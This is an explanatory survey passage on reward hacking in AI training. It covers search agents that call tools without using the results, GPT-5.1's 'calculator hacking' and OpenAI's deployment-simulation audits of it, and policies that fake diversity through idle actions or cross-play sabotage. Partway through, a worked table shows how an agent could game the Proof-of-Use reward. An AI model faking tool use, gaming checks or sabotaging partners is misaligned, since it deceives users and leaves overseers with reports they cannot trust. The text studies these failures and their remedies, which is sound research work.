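Existing training pipelines contain simpler filters of this kind. Hou and colleagues had the base model answer each candidate training question eight times and discarded those it got right more than 90% of the time, meaning all eight times. Their aim was efficiency, but the filter also removes many questions on which a crop would add nothing. The S1-VL team looked for worked examples whose image operations contributed nothing to the solution, then deleted the operations and kept the text so that the model would also see cases where it should answer directly. Without this step, the model called the tool more often and aimed it less accurately, and accuracy on a medical benchmark fell from 58.4% to 51.4%.

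Comparing groups of responses roughly doubles the number of responses to generate, and small groups give noisy estimates. With eight responses in each group and a success rate near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 25 percentage points, so a real benefit of that size would often go undetected. The comparison also assigns one benefit to the whole question, so if most responses with the tool succeed because they crop the right region, a response that crops the wrong region and guesses correctly would share the bonus. Checking the content of each crop would help. Altering the crop to see whether the answer changes would also help, and some rewards for text retrieval take this approach.

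Early in training, a model that uses its tool badly does worse with it than without it. Pixel Reasoner's base model did 26 percentage points worse. A reward based on measured benefit would then discourage the calls the model needs for practice and recreate the learning trap. Training on worked examples before reinforcement learning reduces this problem. So would a temporary reward for attempts, withdrawn once the model uses the tool well enough for a comparison with and without it to be informative.

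## Search calls that do not inform the answer

Training a language model to search raises the same problem as requiring it to crop images. The model can issue a plausible query, ignore the results and answer from memory, because a query takes only a few words and the training data already contains the answers to many questions. A wrong answer from memory may then be worse than an admitted guess, because the searches make it look as if the model had checked.

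### Rewards for format and answers

A research agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as web search, reads the result and reasons again, until it is ready to answer. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, give the reward that such agents usually receive during reinforcement learning:

```
R = λ · R_format + (1 − λ) · R_answer
```

R_format checks whether the reasoning, tool calls and answer follow the prescribed syntax. R_answer scores the final answer, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Neither term depends on what a search returned, so a well-formed query earns the same format reward whether it finds the right page or nothing useful.

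Ma and colleagues define tool-call hacking as earning a high reward under this scheme while the agent's reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. They expect that such an agent may settle on one tool or one kind of call regardless of the question, and that its reasoning and answer may stay the same when someone alters the search results. They apply the term only to tools that retrieve information. The output of a calculator or a program usually goes straight into the answer, so mistakes with those tools are easier to see.

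They blame existing rewards for rewarding agents for calling tools rather than for using what the tools return. The formula supports only part of this diagnosis, because it contains no bonus for a call, and calling a tool is optional in the loop they describe. If the format check rejects every response without a call, it acts as a participation constraint, and the simplest well-formed query satisfies it. Otherwise, the agent has no direct incentive to make useless calls, but also no reason to stop making them.

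### What the choice of tools reveals

The main evidence for tool-call hacking comes from DeepResearcher, an earlier agent that its developers trained with format and answer rewards to search and browse the web. Ma and colleagues tracked how evenly such an agent spread its calls over the available tools during training. Their measure is the entropy of tool choice. If pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools, then:

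```
H = − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K
```

H is 1 when the agent uses all tools equally and 0 when it uses only one. H fell steadily as DeepResearcher trained. DeepResearcher+, a version trained with a larger set of tools, ended up sending 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages found. If it had three tools and the other 2.2% of calls went to the third, H would be about 0.22.

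These figures describe which tools the agent called, not whether it used the results. An agent that always searches and relies on every result has an entropy of 0, while one that spreads its calls evenly across the tools and ignores all the results has an entropy of 1. For short factual questions, the snippets on a results page may be enough, in which case opening the pages would waste time.

The only direct test of whether an agent depends on its tool results is a single worked example. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the word "content" and kept its structure. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and went on to its next check. The agent trained with Ma and colleagues' method wrote that the result contained nothing relevant and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues state that this contrast holds across questions and steps, but give no rate.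 The CodeV audit of image crops, in contrast, measured how often tampering with the crops changed the answer.

Other results in the same paper suggest that DeepResearcher's searches often do inform its answers. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 38.9, compared with 13.5 for a model answering without any tools. Some of that gap may come from training rather than search, but an agent whose searches rarely informed its answers would be unlikely to gain so much. The evidence shows that DeepResearcher can carry on as if an empty result had been informative, but not how often it answers correctly without any help from the search.

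### Citing evidence and testing the verdict

The remedy, also called Proof-of-Use, gives the agent separate rewards for stating what it used. Every passage that a tool returns has an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must begin its reasoning by saying "yes" or "no" to whether the result was helpful. After a "yes", it must list the identifiers of the passages it relies on, and after a "no" it must cite nothing.

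The citation reward for a step is +1 if the verdict and citation have the right syntax, agree with each other and refer only to passages that exist, and −1 otherwise. The agent receives the average over all steps that follow a tool call, or 0 if it never called a tool.

A sensitivity reward then tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. Let q be the model's probability of "yes" after seeing the real results. If the verdict was "yes", the training program replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic and computes the new probability q′. The reward is q − q′, so a model whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 earns 0.8. If the verdict was "no", the program replaces one of the returned passages with an invented passage that seems relevant to the question, and the reward is q′ − q. Ma and colleagues apply this test to one randomly chosen step in each attempt. The test takes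 little computation because the model recomputes only the verdict.

The last component scores the answer in two ways. A judge model rates from 0 to 1 how well the cited passages support the answer, and a model also judges whether the answer is correct. The weight α on support starts high and falls as the agent's recent accuracy rises:

```
answer score = α · support + (1 − α) · correctness
total reward = (citation + sensitivity + answer score) / 3
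```

If the basic format is invalid, the total is −1. The moving weight is meant to help early in training, when correct answers are rare, by using a support score to give the agent something to learn from sooner. Removing the support score made training unstable, and it often collapsed in its later stages. Testing two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and raised the final score.

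### A cheap way to satisfy the citation rule

The citation rule checks only form, so an agent can satisfy it without reading anything. It can write "no" after every tool call, cite nothing, and collect the full +1 each time. The other two rewards are meant to discourage this. To check whether they do, we can total the rewards for several behaviors on a question the agent could answer correctly from memory. The table assumes a support weight of 0.2 (as might hold late in training), a support score of 0 when the agent cites nothing, and a sensitivity reward of 0.8 whenever the verdict follows the evidence.

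| Behavior, with a correct answer | Citation | Sensitivity | Answer score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Search, then "no" whatever the result | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Irrelevant search, correctly marked unhelpful | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Relevant search, cited, but answer from memory | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Relevant search, cited and used | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

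One pointless search more than doubles the reward for an answer the agent already knew. The sensitivity reward penalizes the simplest version of this behavior, in which the agent's verdict never changes. But an agent can run a pointless search and truthfully report that it was pointless. When the training program then inserts a relevant-looking passage, the agent changes its verdict to "yes" and earns the sensitivity reward too. Its total reward is only 0.07 below that of a useful search, and the difference shrinks as the weight on support declines.

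The last two rows of the table are identical because the sensitivity test measures the verdict, not the answer. A model that recognizes relevant text well can pass the test, cite the passage and still answer from memory, as long as the passage happens to agree with that answer. Replacing the evidence and having the agent generate the rest of the attempt again would test the answer itself, but it would take more compute.

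The agent has more incentive to search usefully when it cannot answer a question from memory, because a useful search raises the chance of a correct answer, which is worth up to 0.27 in this example. The method is therefore most open to degenerate fulfillment on questions where searching is least necessary, as with crop quotas on easy images. Ma and colleagues do not report how often their trained agent marked results as unhelpful, which would be a simple way to look for the behavior in the third row.

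### Benchmark results

The researchers trained their agent from the open model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and 2Wiki, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They tested it on both sets and five others. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model accepted, and F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer. The last column gives the best F1 among rival agents.

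| Question set | Proof-of-Use, judged | DeepResearcher+, judged | Proof-of-Use, F1 | Best rival, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67.2 | 61.7 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| 2Wiki | 78.0 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 61.2 |
| Natural Questions | 67.2 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 45.4 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| MuSiQue | 34.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 27.1 |
| Bamboogle | 74.6 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| PopQA | 61.2 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 51.1 |

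Proof-of-Use scored 4 to 11 points higher than DeepResearcher+, which had the same tools, when the judge graded the answers. A rival scored slightly higher on F1 for three of the seven datasets. This difference matters because the Proof-of-Use reward includes a model's judgment of correctness, so training may have taught the agent to phrase answers in a way that such judges accept. Training began with worked examples by GPT-5. Imitating those examples without reinforcement learning gave much lower scores, 45.5 on HotpotQA and 41.9 on 2Wiki, so the examples alone cannot account for the improvement.

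The Proof-of-Use agent was also less affected by an irrelevant tool. When Ma and colleagues added one, its score on BioASQ fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. Proof-of-Use also varied its mix of tools more from task to task. All of this is consistent with an agent that uses what its tools return, but measuring how often altered tool results change its final answers would be a more direct test.

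### Charging for unnecessary calls

Proof-of-Use does not check whether a search was necessary. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study that question in an experiment with no minimum requirement and no bonus for searching. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 math problems, for which a Python interpreter is useful. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index, to the factual questions only. After training, they attached the cue to math problems.

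With that label, the model searched the web on 40.1% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school math questions, compared with 0.9% without it. On harder problems, the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%. The searches barely affected the results. The model solved 83.0% of the school problems with the label and 84.4% without it, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have little reason to suspect the extra searches.

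Attaching cues that suggested programming to the math problems in training had no comparable effect on the use of Python for factual questions. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the model had formed a reliable habit of searching but no similar habit of writing code, since its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% in training while its accuracy on math hardly changed. When they attached the programming cues to factual questions instead, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points, which suggests that the meaning of the cue also matters. In another experiment with a different cue, the effect was clear when at least 80% of the questions carrying the cue were factual, and almost absent at 70%. These results come from one small model and one training run per condition, so the exact threshold may not carry over to other settings.

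These searches are not degenerate fulfillment in the strict sense, since there was no requirement to fulfill. They show that needless calls can become more common even without a requirement, because a reward for correct answers doesn't penalize them. A designer who finds useless searches in an agent trained under a quota therefore can't assume that the quota caused them.

The remedy in *Spurious Tool Use* is a charge for each unnecessary call:

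```
total reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 · (number of unnecessary calls)
```

A judge model, GPT-5 Nano, is given the question, the type of tool and the tool's input. It counts a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without that tool. Two unnecessary calls cancel the reward for a correct answer. With this penalty, web searches on math problems fell to 0.3% or less in every condition, and accuracy on the school problems roughly matched or exceeded accuracy without any cue.

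For math problems, however, the right number of web searches is close to zero, so an agent that had stopped searching would produce the same figures. Behavior on factual questions is a better test of the charge. The judge also never sees the search results or what the model does with them, so when a question requires a search, the model can run one, ignore the results and guess without penalty. The charge depends on whether a call is needed, while Proof-of-Use is meant to check whether the agent used what it found. Subtracting the charge from the Proof-of-Use total would remove most of the incentive for the pointless searches in the table above, because on a question the agent can already answer, an irrelevant search correctly marked unhelpful would gain it about 0.10 instead of 0.60.

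### Rewards for covering every required step

Some training tasks require a sequence of calls, such as finding a customer's account, checking its balance and making a transfer. The natural reward is recall, the share of the required calls that the agent makes. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, point out that recall favors extra calls. An extra call raises recall if it matches a required step and has no effect otherwise, so an agent that is unsure which of two tools to use does best by calling both.

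Their training system, PROVE, runs the agent's calls on 20 simulated services, including banking, email and a calendar. Its recall term also requires the calls to come in a workable order. To discourage padding, they add a penalty for calls beyond a budget that grows with the task:

```
B = n + ⌈0.5 · n⌉
penalty = 0.5 · max(0, calls − B) / B
```

Here n is the number of calls in the reference solution. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six, so two extra calls incur no penalty. Nine calls incur a penalty of 0.25, which is weighted by 0.15 and so lowers the total reward by about 0.04. Completing one more of the four steps adds 0.125 through the recall term. Leaving aside the other parts of the reward, three calls beyond the budget are worthwhile if together they have more than a 30% chance of completing a missing step. The penalty limits very long sequences of calls but still allows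 a lot of guessing.

Calls with wrong values can also satisfy recall in PROVE. A call matches a required step if it names the right function and fills in the right fields, whatever their values, so a transfer of the wrong amount would count. To address this, Abdelaziz and colleagues added a reward for correct values, with a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for recall. Another term checks that each call runs without an error. This excludes some wrong values, such as an account number that doesn't exist, but not a wrong amount that the account can cover.

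Their evidence that recall causes excess calls is indirect, because they report scores rather than numbers of calls. For a 4-billion-parameter model, removing the penalty lowered the score on a benchmark of multi-step tool use from 29.0 to 25.0. A stricter version that penalized every call beyond the reference number lowered it further, to 22.4. This suggests that agents need some spare calls to look things up, and that a cap set too tightly is worse than no cap. But these differences may not be much larger than the variation between training runs. When the researchers changed only the model that generated the training data, the same score fell by 6.4 points, and they describe that comparison's results as within noise.

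### A browser used as a calculator

The clearest case in a widely used product is from ChatGPT. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this calculator hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A log of browser calls would show that the tool ran, but the call brought in no information from the web.

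OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies this as reward hacking. The cause was a mistaken reward in training, not a formal constraint such as a minimum number of searches, but the logic is the same as in the sham-check example. If a reward credits use of the browser without checking what the browser did, a sum earns as much as a search and takes less work, since the model doesn't have to read pages or reconcile what they say. OpenAI's name for the behavior in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", suggests that the model also avoids having to cite the sources a real search would have produced.

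To find such behavior before release, Williams and colleagues simulate a deployment. They take conversations between the previous model and users who allow OpenAI to use their data, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and a grading model estimates how often each known kind occurs. When they applied the audit to GPT-5.1 after its release, it found calculator hacking. They conclude that the audit would have found this behavior before release, even though the older conversations came from a model that had not shown it, but caution that one fairly common behavior is limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

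OpenAI describes GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking as the highest rate of misaligned behavior in its comparison of these models. In the same comparison, GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true in about 322 of every 100,000 replies, so GPT-5.1's calculator hacking rate was presumably higher than that. The calculator hacking rate fell by about thirtyfold or more to 11.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, then rose to 35.2 for GPT-5.4. These rates count all replies, most of which probably involve neither a search nor arithmetic. The share of browser calls that were really calculations could be much higher, and it would be a better measure of how the model uses the tool.

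The simulation failed to predict the rise with GPT-5.4. It forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 21 times as high, the largest error among the 20 behaviors that Williams and colleagues tracked. They had fixed the forecast after the release but before they looked at the corresponding production data. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given an error of about a factor of 3. The simulation was far more accurate on a related behavior, misstating or inventing tool results, for which it forecast 198 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 207.

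They attribute most of the error on calculator hacking to differences between the simulated and real environments. When they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, the simulation still produced too little calculator hacking, so a change in what users asked could not be the main reason. They suspect the simulation sampled replies through a different technical setup from ChatGPT's, and they report having since corrected this. A test for sham tool use can therefore miss most of it if the tools, or the way the model reaches them, differ from the product's.

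OpenAI has continued to publish estimates of this kind. The GPT-5.4 system card, published in March 2026, added calculator hacking to its checks for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI concluded from the estimates overall that very significant increases in misaligned behavior were unlikely. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported that some rates of deceptive behavior were higher than for GPT-5.4 and others lower. Its text did not single out calculator hacking, and it warned that the estimates probably contained meaningful bias. By July, the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI could not compare the April forecasts of disallowed content with GPT-5.5's behavior in production (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). If the same changes affected the estimates of deceptive behavior, those April estimates cannot be checked against production either.

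## Policies required to differ from one another

A coverage constraint can apply to a group of policies as well as to a single one. A designer may want several policies that perform the same task in different ways, for example to give a robot a second gait in case a leg fails, or to train an assistant with many kinds of partner before it works with people. Ordinary training often produces near-copies, so the designer requires the policies to differ. This requirement is separate from randomness within one policy and from variety among the texts a language model writes. But policies can differ in many ways that don't affect strategy, and those differences usually reduce reward the least.

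### Pairwise constraints and measures of difference

Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, write the requirement as a constrained program for M policies:

```
maximize    J(π₁) + J(π₂) + … + J(π_M)
subject to  D(πⱼ, πₖ) ≥ δ    for every pair j ≠ k
```

J is a policy's expected reward, D measures the difference between two policies, and δ is the minimum difference required. Each pair of policies adds one constraint, so ten policies have 45 constraints.

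Whether two policies count as different depends on the measure D. An action-based measure compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action in the same state, and averages over states. An occupancy-based measure compares how often the policies visit each state. Fu and colleagues argue for a measure based on state distance, which also accounts for how far apart the visited states are.

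They illustrate the choice with a five-by-five grid, which an agent must cross from the top left corner to the bottom right in eight moves. Two policies weave along the diagonal and look almost the same, while another follows the boundary. The table compares the two diagonal paths with each other and one of them with the boundary path.

| Measure | Two diagonal paths | Diagonal and boundary path |
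|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | small | large |
| KL divergence of actions | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of whole paths | log 2 | log 2 |
| Share of moves on which the policies disagree | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Euclidean distance between actions | 2.6 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance between positions | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Earth mover's distance between positions | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The first four measures after human judgment in the table are action-based. The boundary path is not more different on any of them, and it is much less different on two. The share of moves shows why. The diagonal paths meet at four cells before the goal, and at each of these one policy goes right while the other goes down, so the policies disagree on four of the eight moves along each path, or 8 of 16 in total. The diagonal and boundary policies disagree only at the starting cell. That choice sends the agent along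 a completely different route, but it counts as just one move on each path, or 2 of 16.

If a designer uses this measure and sets δ to 1/4, the two diagonal policies pass and the pair with different routes fails. Raising δ to 1/2 doesn't change this. All the paths are equally short, so the agent loses no reward by choosing the near-copies. A constraint on KL divergence is even easier to satisfy, because the divergence becomes infinite when one policy always takes an action that the other never takes.

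Occupancy-based measures have a different weakness, which is that they capture whether two paths visit different cells but not how far apart those cells are. Fu and colleagues compare the boundary path with two others, one close to the same boundary and one far from it. Neither shares any cells with the boundary path, so an occupancy-based measure gives both pairs the same score.

### The idle footballer

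The same problem arises in Google Research Football, a simulated football game in which one learning system can control a whole team. Fu and colleagues describe an attack in which one player stands idle far behind the ball. If that player issues random commands that have no effect on the attack, two policies can differ greatly on an action-based measure even though their other players do exactly the same thing. The team then satisfies the diversity requirement without learning a second way to score.

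This is similar to the sham check, except that the sham check reduced reward by 0.1 and the idle player doesn't reduce it at all. The reward lost per unit of credit is therefore zero, and so is the multiplier. Raising δ may only increase the number of idle players. If the measure averages disagreement over a team of eleven, one idle player can contribute at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so a δ of 0.25 requires three.

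However, the multiplier can also be zero when the diversity is real. In the grid, the diagonal and boundary routes are equally short, so policies can take different routes without losing reward. The designer has to look at what the policies do to tell whether the diversity is real.

Penalizing idle commands could remove this loophole, but Fu and colleagues point out that doing so would require knowledge of the specific game. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, in which a humanoid robot wiggles a finger at some moment in the episode instead of learning a new way to walk. An agent has so many possible sequences of actions that it can always find a new one without changing anything important.

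### Measuring the distance between states

The measure that Fu and colleagues propose pairs states visited by one policy with states visited by the other, and averages a function of the distance between them:

```
D(πᵢ, πⱼ) = E[ g( d(s, s′) ) ]
```

Here s is a state from the first policy, s′ is a state from the second, d is the distance between them, and g is an increasing function that scales it. One version uses a fixed formula for the distance, and the other trains a neural network to estimate the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that would turn one policy's set of visited states into the other's. Because both versions compare states, commands that leave an idle player standing in the same place no longer earn credit.

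Training all the policies together is difficult because each policy's constraints depend on all the others. A simpler method trains one policy at a time and requires each new one to differ from those already finished. This can lose reward, since an early policy may lie between two good strategies and rule out both. Fu and colleagues prove that if the difference measure D is a metric, training one policy at a time with a minimum difference of δ/2 gives at least as much total reward as the best joint solution with a minimum of δ.

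The proof starts by ranking the policies in the best joint solution from highest to lowest reward. When the one-at-a-time method chooses its Nth policy, it has already fixed N − 1 others. Each of these can be closer than δ/2 to at most one policy in the joint solution, because two such policies would be less than δ apart. The fixed policies therefore exclude at most N − 1 of the joint solution's best N, leaving at least one available. So the Nth policy earns at least as much reward as the Nth best in the joint solution, and summing over all N gives the theorem.

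The theorem doesn't require the distance to be meaningful, so it would hold even for one that counted an idle player's commands. It is useful in practice because it shows that the easier method loses at most half of the measured difference. In a small navigation task with five landmarks, joint training found routes to 2.2 of them on average, while training the policies one at a time found routes to 4.5.

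Fu and colleagues built the SIPO algorithm on these two ideas. It adjusts a multiplier for each earlier policy during training. In three football scenarios (three attackers against one defender, a counterattack, and a corner kick), they judged success by the number of different passing routes among four policies, a count not used in training.

| Training method | Three against one | Counterattack | Corner |
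|---|---|---|---|
| SIPO, learned state distance | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Same algorithm, action-based measure | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| SIPO, fixed distance formula | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Same formula, with actions added to the state | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| No requirement, four separate runs | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

These are averages over three repetitions, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The corner results are clearer. When the researchers added the players' actions to the state, all four policies used the same passing route in every repetition. This was worse than having no diversity requirement, which gave two routes on average. Adding the actions made the measure more complete in one sense, but it also let the policies differ without moving the ball differently. In the scenario with only three attackers, where few players can be idle, adding the actions did no harm.

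Action-based measures also performed well in a StarCraft combat task where both units took part in the attack. On the harder of two maps, a method that used such a measure scored 0.070 for the spread of visited states, compared with 0.072 for the better version of SIPO. Action-based measures are least reliable where many actions don't matter.

Policies that really differed from one another performed worse. On a simulated humanoid robot, the policies trained with the learned distance had the greatest variety of joint forces, but their average reward was about 3,760, compared with 5,300 for ordinary training. In one set of corner-kick policies, the win rate fell from 78% for the first policy to 57%, 56% and 31% for the next three. The results varied a lot between repetitions, but the fourth policy won so rarely that it is a doubtful example of a new winning strategy.

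### What counts as a meaningful distance

A distance between states is useful only if the state describes what the designer cares about. Fu and colleagues warn that if the state includes many irrelevant features, the policies may differ only in those. For football, they used the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball, and left out the opponents. Commands that have no effect then add no distance, but a player who wanders to a different corner while the others attack could still add some.

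The learned distance still found three passing routes when the state included as many random numbers as real features. Random noise has the same distribution under every policy, so it creates no lasting difference between policies. A feature that the agent can easily control but that doesn't affect the task is a greater risk than noise, because the agent can set it to a different value in each policy.

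Fu and colleagues had a related problem in their own evaluation. They first measured football diversity by the entropy of the visited states, which is higher when a group of policies covers more varied situations. Four policies trained without any requirement to differ kept passing to the same player but scored 0.0397, while four SIPO policies with four different passing patterns scored 0.0378. They explain that a change in shooting position can alter the state much more than an extra pass between nearby players. They replaced the entropy score with the number of passing routes, which reflects a human judgment about what makes two football strategies different.

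### Difference as failure to cooperate

In cooperative games, the difference between policies can be measured by their reward on the task. A policy plays with a copy of itself in self-play and with a different policy in cross-play. Two cooks who walk different routes but divide the work in the same way can swap partners without losing reward. If one expects ingredients from the left and the other from the right, a mixed pair may fail. Low cross-play reward might therefore identify strategies that really differ.

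*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives a small game in which this works. Two players each make three choices between left and right, without seeing each other's choices. The team earns a reward S if the first player's first choice and the second player's last choice are both left. The other four choices don't matter, so 16 of the 64 possible sequences earn S. One other sequence earns a different reward, G. When the researchers trained two policies with an action-based measure, both almost always learned to earn S, and any difference between them was in choices that didn't matter. When they instead subtracted the cross-play reward from the second policy's self-play reward, another way of earning S was worth nothing, and the second policy consistently found G.

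The players in that game can't observe their partners, which prevents a form of cheating possible in most games. During training, the algorithm rewards a policy for doing well with its copy and badly with others. A policy that can tell which partner it has can earn this reward by cooperating with its copy and deliberately failing with everyone else.

Sarkar and colleagues call the recognition step a handshake and describe one in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. One cook puts a plate in an odd place. A copy of the same policy picks it up, and the two cook normally. Any other partner leaves it there, and the first cook sabotages the game. That partner's policy may divide up the cooking in the same way as the first cook's, but their low joint score makes the two policies count as different. This behavior barely reduces self-play reward, because the handshake is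 brief and the sabotage occurs only in situations that never arise in self-play. Cui and colleagues found the same behavior in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Agents trained this way recognized unfamiliar partners and ended the game by playing cards they knew to be unplayable.

### Mixed-play

To remove the incentive for sabotage, Sarkar and colleagues add a third kind of episode, called mixed-play. During a random-length opening, the algorithm picks each player's action from either of two policies. The policy under training gets no reward for this part, then plays the rest of the episode with a copy of itself for the normal reward. Rewarded play may now follow a plate that nobody has picked up, so the policy loses reward if it treats the plate as a signal to sabotage. The full method, CoMeDi, trains on all three kinds of episode, with a weight β on mixed-play.

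The researchers tested the weight in a game where two players move along a line of five spaces and score a point whenever they land on the same space. Stepping off the line is never sensible, because it ends the game with a penalty. The researchers trained a second policy to differ from an existing one.

| Weight β | Self-play reward | Cross-play reward | Difference | Cross-play games where a player leaves the line |
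|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 2.01 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 1.71 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 1.27 | 0% |

The gap between self-play and cross-play is the usual sign of diversity, but it is widest in the row with sabotage, so a designer who selected for the widest gap would choose the saboteur. With the remedy's weight set to 0.5, the policy earned the maximum self-play reward and cooperated best with a hand-written partner that preferred to move left. With a weight of 1, the remedy began to suppress real diversity, and the two policies coordinated perfectly in 24% of cross-play games.

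Sarkar and colleagues also trained Overcooked agents on groups of eight policies and had 25 people play with the agents. In a layout where the cooks easily block each other, the agent trained with mixed-play averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for the agent trained on cross-play minimization alone and 3.25 for an expert human partner. This is good evidence that removing sabotage makes the policies more useful for training. It is weaker evidence of how varied the policies are, because 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the convention that plain self-play had already found.

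Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, measured sabotage in a task where two agents must meet at one of four points. An agent could sabotage an episode by leaving the area. Policies trained only to lower cross-play reward left in 59% of cross-play episodes on average, and CoMeDi policies in 9%. They reduced the rate to 1.1% by simulating self-play from every state reached in cross-play, whereas CoMeDi does this from only one state per episode. They chose this task because leaving the area is easy to detect, and they acknowledge that sabotage is hard to define in more complex games.

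### Policies that are best responses to some partner

Mixed-play keeps a policy from being sure who its partner is. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with one move and nothing to observe to show that this can't be a complete solution. The first player picks a row, the second picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

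| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The sensible pair of conventions is A with C and B with E. Each earns 1 in self-play, and both mixed pairings earn 0. If the first convention uses D instead of C, its self-play reward falls to 0.9, but the reward when its second player meets a partner who plays B falls from 0 to −1. The team gives up 0.1 of reward for one unit of measured difference, the same loss per unit of credit as in the sham check. The sabotage is worthwhile if the training objective subtracts cross-play reward with a weight above 0.1. Making the second player unsure of its partner doesn't prevent the sabotage, because D earns less than C whatever the partner does.

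Lauffer and colleagues therefore allow only policies that are a best response to at least one possible partner, meaning that no other policy would earn more with that partner. D is not a best response to any partner, so the restriction excludes it. C is a best response to A, and E is a best response to B, so the genuine pair of conventions remains.

Checking this condition directly would require a search over all possible partners. The proposed method, rational policy gradient, avoids this search by giving each policy a training partner called a manipulator. The policy learns only to maximize its reward with its manipulator, so it has no incentive to sabotage. The manipulator is trained on the diversity objective. It predicts how its behavior will affect the policy's next learning steps, and acts so that the policy learns a convention incompatible with those of the other policies. The researchers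 discard the manipulators after training.

They compared three methods in cramped room, one of the standard Overcooked kitchens.

| Method | Self-play reward | Cross-play reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play minimization | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Cross-play minimization with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

The high apparent diversity in the first two rows came from sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues inspected the games and found that in cross-play these agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. Without an incentive to sabotage, the policies cooperated perfectly with each other. They conclude that this kitchen contains very little genuine diversity.

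This affects how to interpret other results from the same Overcooked kitchen. Loo and colleagues report that their agents served 10.2 dishes in self-play and 0.4 in cross-play, the widest gap of the three methods they compared. They take such gaps as evidence of diversity. They found a low sabotage rate in the meeting task but did not measure sabotage in Overcooked. Their test would not detect an agent that blocks the plates, because such an agent never leaves an area or ends an episode.

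The conclusion about the kitchen may be somewhat too strong. In another experiment, Lauffer and colleagues used the same method to look for weaknesses in a fixed policy that earned 240 in self-play in cramped room. They found a partner that reduced the reward to 4.6 without sabotage. The fixed policy relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, while the partner went counterclockwise. The kitchen therefore allows at least two incompatible conventions. Cui and colleagues had already noted that low cross-play can come from policies that fail at the slightest deviation from expected behavior. The cross-play reward of 240 may also be partly due to a small share of training in which the policies play with one another, which Lauffer and colleagues include to help them handle unfamiliar partners. Their result does show that a cook can do as well as possible in this kitchen and still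 cooperate with others, so a requirement for low cross-play adds a condition that isn't necessary for good cooking.

The method ran about three times slower than ordinary cross-play minimization, and Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that training always converges to policies that are best responses.

### Tasks with only one good strategy

Lauffer and colleagues give another one-move game in which the second player has a single sensible action, E, which yields a reward of 1 whatever the first player does. C yields 0.9 if the first player chooses A, D yields 0.9 if the first player chooses B, and each yields 0 otherwise. Cross-play minimization produces the conventions A with C and B with D, which earn 0.9 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. Both of these seemingly distinct strategies are worse than playing E. With rational policy gradient, both policies play E and show no diversity.

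If a task has only one good strategy, policies that all use it won't differ enough to meet a minimum difference requirement. The policies must either meet the requirement in a degenerate way or miss it. The program at the start of this section forces them to meet it whenever degenerate behavior is possible, because it maximizes reward only among policies that satisfy the requirement. A large diversity bonus has a similar effect. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such objectives can score a varied set of wrong actions higher than a repetitive set of correct ones.

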